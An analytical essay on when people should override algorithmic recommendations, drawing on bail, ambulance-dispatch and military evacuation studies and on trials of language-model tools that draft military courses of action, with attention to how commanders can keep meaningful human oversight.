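Professionals deciding real cases often override badly too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. The judges worked in one US city and the data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance.

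If a person cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, their overrides help only when the tool is wrong more than half the time. Such a person refuses both kinds at the same rate, so w equals c and the condition reduces to 1 − q > q.

The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Some people are therefore skilled at overriding, though few of these judges were. A staff could test dispatchers on simulated cases to find those with this skill and give them more discretion.

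This is difficult to measure in real operations. Nobody sees what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided otherwise, so Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes. Evacuation records likewise do not show how a patient would have fared in the other vehicle.

### A randomised trial with ambulance dispatchers

The closest real-world test of the override condition comes from two Swedish dispatch centres. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In a random half of these situations, the screen marked the patient a machine-learning model rated as highest risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient.

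The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the worst National Early Warning Score (NEWS), or to one tied for worst. They calculated the scores afterwards, mainly from the pulse, temperature and other vital signs that ambulance crews had recorded. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers were right 62.5 percent of the time without the tool and 68.3 percent with it. Choosing at random would have scored 55.7 percent. The tool also seemed to speed up decisions, as the median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96.

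Dispatchers followed the tool in 80.9 percent of cases. Spangler and colleagues estimated afterwards that they would have been right 72.2 percent of the time if they had always followed it. The order is the same as in the hotel-review task:

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird identification | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Ambulance priority in Sweden | 62.5% | 72.2% (estimate) | 68.3% |

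These figures give a rough idea of w and c. In every 100 situations there were about 19 overrides, which lowered the number of correct choices by 3.9. If each override either corrected a mistake or spoiled a good choice, about 7.6 corrected mistakes and 11.5 spoiled good choices. The dispatchers would then have corrected 27 percent of the tool's mistakes and spoiled 16 percent of its good recommendations, above the 10.5 percent at which they would have broken even. Overrides that did neither would lower both shares but not change the net loss.

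The tool marked each recommendation as high or low confidence. High-confidence recommendations were right 78.5 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 67.4 percent, yet dispatchers followed both about equally often. Spangler and colleagues estimated that following the tool when its confidence was high, and keeping the dispatchers' choices otherwise, would have scored 71.8 percent, almost as much as always following the tool. Nearly all the loss therefore came from dispatchers overriding high-confidence recommendations.

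The trial is less informative about cases in which dispatchers are most likely to have information the model lacks. Dispatchers left out situations in which geography or conditions at the scene affected the choice, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold or one who already had medical staff present. The trial therefore suggests that dispatchers should not override the model's ranking on medical grounds, but it did not test whether they should override it because a road is closed.

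The measure may also have favored the tool. The researchers chose the weights in the tool's risk score so that it would predict much as NEWS does, while a dispatcher might reasonably have prioritized a patient in severe pain with normal vital signs.

The tool's benefit is uncertain. The p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make the result nonsignificant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated a comparison to get the tool's advice after the computer had assigned them to work without it. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) rate the trial as having a high risk of bias in their review of 18 studies, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*.

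The only other randomised trial in that review tested software that monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of cardiac arrests with its alerts and 90.5 percent without them, not a significant difference. According to Spangler and colleagues, the trial's researchers blamed dispatchers for not following the alerts. But only 17.8 percent of the alerts were correct, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt them. Encouraging people to trust a tool more helps only if they trust it less than its accuracy justifies.

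### Thirty-two students and no machine

The best recent data on how people manage a large evacuation come from the Medical Evacuation Wargaming Initiative (MEWI), a training simulation that Fischer and colleagues built for the US Army's evacuation course. In April 2025, 32 participants split into two teams and spent 90 minutes evacuating simulated casualties from two Hawaiian islands to ships. Most participants were evacuation helicopter pilots or medical operations officers.

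On average, urgent patients took far longer than the one-hour standard to reach a Role 2 facility, while priority patients arrived within their four-hour standard. An observer saw up to 40 percent of the ground vehicles idle at any given time, although 79 percent of the deaths happened before patients reached even the first level of care. Participants relied heavily on helicopters. At one collection point, patients accumulated for about 100 minutes of simulated time because a request for air support did not reach the people who could approve it.

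Afterwards, 78.2 percent of participants agreed that the exercise had made them more confident in their ability to make critical planning decisions under time pressure. They could have agreed even if they thought they had done badly, since they may have learned a lot from their mistakes, and the debriefing showed them graphs of what went wrong. The survey did not measure whether their decisions had improved, and no participant played the scenario again.

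These results do not show that an algorithm would have done better, because no algorithm played the same scenario. Fischer and colleagues think the one-hour standard may have been impossible to meet with so many casualties. The scenario also ran six to eight times faster than real time, which would handicap people much more than software. The idle vehicles suggest there was room for improvement, but some may have been too far from the patients to help.

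Fischer and colleagues are building an extension called MEDEVAC-X to compare human planning with algorithms. To measure the value of overrides, they would need to give the same casualties to people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's recommendations. Some runs should also include events missing from the algorithm's model, such as a helicopter breakdown that only the players hear about. The lack of such runs was the Swedish trial's main omission.

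### Whether values resist numbers

Jenkins and colleagues also argue that AI lacks the emotional intelligence needed for tough ethical decisions. The obvious reply is that a commander can express values as weights, which software will apply in the same way at any hour.

A dispatcher who refuses to use numbers still has to weigh one patient against another. In the example with one helicopter, suppose the dispatcher multiplies the priority patient's scores by m. Holding the helicopter is better if 6p > 0.4m, where p is the chance of an urgent request. A dispatcher who sends the helicopter when p is 10 percent is acting as if m were at least 1.5. If the same dispatcher holds it the next night when p is 8 percent, they are acting as if m were below 1.2. Unless something else differed between the two nights, one patient got a worse decision for no reason.

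But something else may well have differed. Perhaps the first patient was terrified and alone, or the unit had lost two soldiers that morning while waiting for a helicopter and was close to refusing to advance. A modeller could add a variable for morale, but nobody can reliably measure morale during a battle, and the dispatcher's judgement may be the best measure available. That is a reason to let people report such facts, and perhaps override the optimiser because of them, but it does not show that people weigh them well. Compassion for the patient on the radio can make a dispatcher neglect one who has not called yet.

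Some moral rules apply whatever the expected score. A commander may decide, for example, that dispatchers must never refuse an urgent patient while a helicopter is free. Software can follow this rule as a fixed constraint, so a value can sometimes be programmed even when it is hard to express as a numerical weight. Rules are harder to write for conflicts that nobody has imagined, but a person who meets one can at least stop and ask the commander.

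Emotional intelligence includes noticing distress and responding to it, but neither requires the dispatcher to have the final say on every request. Panic in a medic's voice is information that software might learn to detect, and a person can comfort a unit whose casualty has to wait even if software chooses the vehicle. A better reason to give the dispatcher the final say might be that soldiers are owed a decision by someone who can answer for it, but this argument would hold even if the dispatcher decided slightly worse than the machine.

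DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding work on AI for battlefield triage (sorting casualties by urgency) in a programme called In the Moment. *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine* (Rakhilin, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's goal as a virtual medic that helps to triage the wounded on any battlefield. It cites work by Molineaux and colleagues (2024) on aligning software with human decision-makers in military triage. Under that approach, the software would learn values from people's choices instead of from weights set by a commander.

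Copying people's choices could capture priorities that experts find hard to put into words. But experts may disagree, and choosing whom to copy is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight. Software that matches an expert perfectly would also copy the expert's mistakes. Rakhilin and colleagues list the programme as still in development and give no results. They also maintain that final decisions about patient care require human input.

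### The case for automating dispatch

The strongest case for automation is that the calculation is too large for a dispatcher to do mentally. Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, note that cities usually send the closest available ambulance. With 20 ambulances, there are about a million combinations of busy and free vehicles. Their software learns a value for each combination, and in their numerical experiments its policy had shorter response times than the usual rule without needing more ambulances. They also cite earlier work in which the best policy cut the share of late arrivals by 18 percent. A dispatcher who overrides the software by intuition is therefore likely to lose some of the gain.

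Human review also takes time. In the 2018 evacuation model, the reward for an urgent patient is proportional to e^(−t/60), where t is the number of minutes until delivery. A two-minute check of every recommendation therefore reduces the total reward for urgent patients by 3.3 percent. If the tool is right 99 percent of the time and the dispatcher corrects half of its mistakes without introducing new ones, only 0.5 percent of decisions improve. To make up for the delay, each correction would have to add more than six times the average reward for an urgent evacuation. With a 15-second check, each correction would still have to add more than 0.8 times that average.

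People can contribute their knowledge without having the final say. If a dispatcher overrides one recommendation because a road is closed, the software may send the next patient down the same road. If the dispatcher reports the closure instead, the software can account for it in every later decision. Medics can report doubts about a patient's category in the same way, and the commander can set the weights and the absolute rules in advance. On this view, the software would then decide each dispatch.

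This is a good argument for routine dispatches. It is weaker when nobody knows how accurate the tool is, as would be true at the start of a new war. The 99 percent figure is an assumption, and in the Swedish trial the tool was right only 72 percent of the time. Checking may also delay the crew less than the calculation suggests, because they can start their engines while the dispatcher asks a question.

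Automation can also fail in ways that any attentive person would notice. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A human check is very valuable here because people would catch almost all such errors and rarely mistake a sensible price for an absurd one. An evacuation tool that sent every helicopter to the same casualty would be making a similarly obvious error. A single wrong assumption could also affect hundreds of dispatches before anyone intervened.

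Lee and colleagues conclude that dispatchers should keep the final decision and the authority to override, as a legal and ethical requirement. Neither of the trials they reviewed showed that overrides improve results. A stricter rule would let dispatchers keep that authority but override a high-confidence recommendation only for a reason missing from the software's data, such as a closed road, a doubtful category or a missing escort. When the software's confidence is low, dispatchers could decide freely, which would have worsened results very little in Sweden.

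A staff would need to record the reason for each override and check later whether overrides made for such reasons led to better decisions. It should also let dispatchers call an immediate stop without giving a reason, because they may sense that something is badly wrong before they can explain it. If dispatchers use the stop often, the staff can review those cases to find out whether the model leaves something out or the dispatchers are refusing good advice.

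## Planning tools that write courses of action with language models

A staff preparing an operation has to write out the options, in sentences and on maps, before a commander can choose among them, whereas an evacuation optimiser selects from actions that its designers listed in advance. Language models can now draft much of the staff's text. The commander usually has more time than a dispatcher, but even with a whole day can know too little about a plan to judge it.

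### From an order to a chosen plan

A course of action is a candidate plan that a staff develops and compares with others before a commander chooses. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into four steps:

1. Mission analysis: the staff works out from the higher headquarters' order what the unit must do, and with what resources and limits.
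2. Development: the staff writes several feasible courses of action.
3. Analysis: the staff plays each one against the enemy's expected actions in a wargame.
4. Selection: the staff compares the results and recommends a course of action, and the commander decides.

Intelligence officers study the terrain, the weather and the enemy throughout.

Mission analysis requires a lot of reading. According to *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on this step, the staff must list its tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks, along with the information the commander still needs, and then restate the mission in one sentence. Some tasks are only implied. For example, an order to take a hill beyond a river implies that medical planners must find a way to bring casualties back across.

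Language models are useful from the start of planning because the order is a text. Members of a brigade staff, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe giving their division's order to an AI tool that picked out tasks, constraints and deadlines. Within an hour, the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order, which lets them begin preparing. Brigades usually take longer. The staff found AI most valuable for clerical work that needed little judgement, and people still had to check and interpret its output.

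### Plans without an objective function

An optimiser scores every option with its objective function, so a dispatcher can see how close the options are. A language model generates a plan as text from the order, the doctrine and its instructions, and has no such function for calculating how much better one plan is than another. A staff can ask it to rate its own plans, but the ratings are also generated text and may change on the next run. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, list inconsistent outputs among the main weaknesses of the commercial models they tried.

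There is no single correct answer to compare a brief with, because two briefs can differ in wording and emphasis and both be sound. *MA-Bench* therefore checks each brief against a list of separate requirements. This can show that a brief left out a constraint, but not which of two complete plans is better.

Staffs usually settle that with evaluation criteria. Suppose one medical plan flies casualties out immediately, and another shelters them until dark and then moves them by road. The staff gives the first plan 5 points for speed and 2 for crew safety, and the second plan 3 and 4, so the totals are equal. If speed counts double, the first plan wins by 12 to 10, and if safety counts double, the second wins by 11 to 9. Whoever chooses the criteria and weights therefore largely chooses the plan. In the staff college experiment described below, an AI agent proposed the criteria, and a commander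 who accepts such a proposal without discussion lets the software help set the goal.

What-if analysis also works differently with a language model than with an optimiser. When a user closes a road in an optimiser's model, the software recalculates the results, but a language model asked about the same closure may write a plausible answer without calculating anything. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for people guarding a simulated site. When a user asked about sending more armed units, the assistant replied that more were available, although its instructions listed only one. To predict results, a staff needs a separate simulator, which has its own assumptions and measure of success.

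### COA-GPT, Thunderforge and a South Korean design

COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses generative AI and military doctrine to produce and compare courses of action. Leaders can express their intent by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings between people and software. The Army took it to Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 for its largest experimental exercise. The laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a goal of cutting planning from hours or days to seconds, but gives no times, error counts or ratings of plans from the exercise. The laboratory still intends to study how such tools change the responsibilities of a planning staff.

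An earlier study of COA-GPT used simulated wargames to score its plans, which the language model does not do itself. According to Price and colleagues' summary, the language model did as well as software trained by reinforcement learning, and could do better when people gave it feedback on its plans.

Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit led by the company Scale AI, combines planning and simulation. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the project would combine language models from Scale AI and Microsoft with a data-sharing system from Anduril, and that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would get the first prototypes. Its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, are meant to simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to The Washington Times (2025).

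The agents can also build the scenario for a simulation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of promotional material about the project, this traditionally takes specialist programmers weeks, and agents can do it in hours. If that is right, far more staffs could run what-if analysis. But when agents write both the plan and its test, the same mistake can appear in both. If they overlook an enemy drone unit in the intelligence annex, the plan will not account for the drones and the simulated enemy will not have any. An officer who has not worked on the plan should therefore check the scenario against the original documents.

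Scale AI promised at the launch that the agents would always work under human oversight, without specifying what the overseer would approve.

Park and colleagues, who work at South Korean defence bodies and a university, propose a different tool for each step. A language model extracts the tasks from the order. Other models combine images, speech and sensor data into a map of the enemy. AI then generates candidate plans, and a wargame simulation estimates each plan's chance of success and likely losses. The commander sees the reasons for each result and keeps final authority. Nobody has tested this design, but it would give the commander much that a language model alone cannot, including a measure of how much better one plan is than another.

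The tool could recommend the wrong plan because its simulation tests each plan against only the most likely enemy action. Suppose the enemy has two possible actions, and the more likely one has a 60 percent chance. Plan A succeeds 90 percent of the time against the more likely action and 30 percent against the other. Plan B succeeds 75 percent of the time against the more likely action and 65 percent against the other. The simulation would favour plan A, although plan B has a 71 percent chance of success over both actions and plan A has 66 percent.

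NATO's Maven Smart System reached full operational capability in August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

### Fourteen students against two

In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist, an instructor at the US Army Command and General Staff College, and Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the college's comparison of a human staff with a team using AI. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis by the usual methods, while two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform. One agent drafted estimates, tasks and risks, and another analysed the enemy and the terrain. A third combined their work into a mission statement and proposed evaluation criteria, and a fourth turned everything into slides.

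The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours, and the pair took two hours, or four person-hours. The pair spent one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products, with no time listed for checking them. Three hours of checking would eliminate the saving in elapsed time, although 12 more officers would be free to help.

Weist and Kepley rated the AI brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on graphics, because the agents could describe a map but not draw it. These percentages are hard to interpret because 100 percent meant an exact match with the students' work, so the AI could lose points for being different even where it was better. Weist and Kepley did find its mission statement clearer than the students'. Each method was run only once, and the article does not identify who did the scoring. The agents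 ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, so the weakness in graphics may not last.

The AI brief also left out elements such as risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions. A commander can easily miss such omissions because every sentence in the brief may be correct.

### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force tested planning tools in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for each trial. The published accounts do not specify which tools used language models, so the results are evidence about fast machine planning in general.

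| Trial in 2025 | People without AI | AI tools, or people using them | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | One scenario by the usual methods | About seven times as fast, with three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Some options not viable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute | 97% of options viable for the best tool |

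In DASH 1, a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*). Because the AI always came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather, and concluded that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans.

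In DASH 3, teams had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. The best of six companies' tools produced a far higher share of workable plans than people did. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations but not the other kinds of operation in the scenario, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted all of this material beforehand so that its software could read it.

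These conditions favoured the machine, but a real war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems. The choice of the best tool matters more, because a staff buying software in advance would not know which of the six would do best, and the Air Force did not publish an average for all of them. The 97 percent also measures only the machine's own output, not how many of the remaining 3 percent a commander would have caught.

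The series has continued, and Henley (2026) reported on another two-week trial in September 2026.

### The claim of 36 percent faster

In October 2026, *Media Monitor* repeated a claim that planning teams using AI agents had completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with quality at least as good as that of control groups. It attributed the result to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". The claim accompanied publicity for an e-book by Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge.

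The publicity leaves out the name of the research organisation, the number of teams and how quality was judged. The original test report does not appear to be public either, so an outsider cannot check the result. It could be right, since the staff college pair saved 60 percent of the time.

Scale AI has also stretched the claim from mission analysis, which is one step in planning, to planning as a whole. Its sponsored page on Defense One, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises a 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis takes 30 percent of a staff's planning time, a 36 percent cut in that step saves about 11 percent overall. DASH 3 has a similar limit, because generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that units can carry out.

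### More options than a staff can check

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War. That is around 300 per problem. If a staff used to spend 16 minutes on a problem and now spends the same time checking options, it has about 95 seconds for each of ten options, or three seconds for each of 300. If a proper check takes five minutes, the staff can check three options in that time.

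Supporters can reply that a staff doesn't need to check every option. In one case in DASH 2, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid. If errors were independent, three randomly chosen options would all be invalid only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³), so a staff that checked three would almost always find a valid one.

But the errors were not independent. A single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the valid share from 70 to more than 90 percent, so one fault caused at least two thirds of the invalid options. An officer unaware of such a fault could approve one bad option after another. Checking three options at random is also a poor way to find an excellent plan, because the chance of including any of the best ten out of 300 is about 10 percent.

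A large number of options is therefore useful only if something ranks them and draws up a shortlist. A commander who sees three plans out of 300 can refuse all three but does not know what the software discarded. The commander has authority and perhaps enough time, but lacks the information to be in the loop for the discarded options.

To reduce this problem, a staff could first use simple programs to remove plans that break physical limits, for example by sending a helicopter beyond its range. Price and colleagues recommend checks of this kind against rules, doctrine and the positions of units. The software could then group the remaining plans by main idea, such as flying casualties out at once or sheltering them until dark, and show the best plan in each group. The commander should approve the rule used to rank the plans beforehand.

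Officers can also read a random sample of the rejected plans. This takes work, but it gives them some evidence of how well the filter performs without having to read every plan. If a tenth of the rejected plans are good, a sample of ten will contain no good plans about 35 percent of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4 percent of the time.

### Measuring whether the commander decides

Most of the published results concern speed, the number of options or the quality of the machine's plans. They do not show whether a commander could have decided otherwise for a good reason. Speed helps the commander's judgement if the staff uses the saved time to examine the plan, but not if headquarters simply shortens the deadline. A tool can also produce more options without giving the commander more real choice.

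Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares reliance on easily counted measures with the American use of enemy body counts in Vietnam, where units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors. In a later survey, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success. A contractor paid by the number of courses of action would have a similar incentive to supply small variations.

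Plan quality and people's ability to catch errors both matter a great deal. Suppose officers reject 70 percent of invalid plans and wrongly reject 5 percent of valid ones. If 70 percent of a tool's plans are valid, about 12 percent of the plans officers approve will still be invalid. If 97 percent are valid, that figure falls to about 1 percent, provided officers stay just as alert.

Price and colleagues tested a language-model assistant with ten employees of CAE, a simulation company that helped build the tool, and the results were discouraging. The participants, none of whom had military experience, guarded a simulated site with and without the assistant. In the busy sessions, which had 14 threats, they investigated about nine threats with the assistant and about 12 without it. They resolved about the same share either way.

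Eye tracking suggests an explanation. Participants spent around a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and less time watching the site. They could type what-if questions but asked only about one substantial question per session on average. The task was closer to dispatching than to planning, the participants were novices, and the assistant produced dense text in a crude interface. A planner with an afternoon to work would probably ask more. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will question a tool just because they can.

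Planting errors in plans would test commanders more directly. A staff could give them three AI-written plans, one of which sends ambulances over a destroyed bridge, and count how many commanders notice. Another group should take the same test with plans that a human staff wrote, since commanders have never understood every detail of those either. The staff college and DASH reports do not include such a measure.

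### The case for speed and the case for understanding

In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026), Dan Tadross and Jared Jonker of Scale AI argue that American planning is dangerously slow. They say a major plan can take two years to write and is often obsolete when it is printed, while a war with China might leave planners less than two days. They compare AI agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each one the opponent makes. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET report, proposes decision support for resupplying ammunition and for planning daily flights, which now follows a 72-hour timetable. CSET's researchers, who have no product to sell, think both could become faster without losing human judgement.

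The chess comparison assumes that the extra moves are good and that writing the plan is what slows an army down. But units still need time to receive an order, move and refuel. Faster drafting helps most when the situation changes while the staff is still preparing a plan, or when the staff would otherwise consider only one option.

Tadross and Jonker also want commanders to move from being "in the loop", which they describe as manually reviewing every packet of data, to being "on the loop". Reviewing every packet would be unworkable, but a commander can leave the data to others and still have to approve the plan before anyone acts on it. Speed is a much stronger reason to automate the reading and drafting than to drop that approval, which takes a small part of the total time.

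Critics worry that officers who no longer write the plan themselves may accept polished text too readily, lose the skill of analysis, and miss conflicts between priorities that a human staff would discover by arguing. Weist and Kepley raise this objection to their own experiment. The 14 students presumably had to settle some disagreements in their five hours. Two students supervising agents would have had fewer, and the commander might never learn that there was a choice.

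Weist and Kepley reply that staffs can use AI for drafts, check its work, and spend the time they save on harder questions. That is reasonable, but their experiment did not measure whether the pair understood the mission as well as the 14 students did, or whether anyone used the three hours saved to examine the plan.

A stronger reply is that commanders have always chosen among plans that other people wrote. They do this by questioning the officers who wrote them, who can explain why they rejected another route or which assumption worries them most. A language model can also answer such questions, but its answer may not describe how it arrived at the plan, and the assistant that invented extra armed units shows that a confident answer can be wrong. A staff could preserve the commander's ability to question a responsible officer by assigning one to each AI-written course of action. That officer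 would check it against the order, look for conflicts with the other plans, and defend it to the commander without the tool's help.
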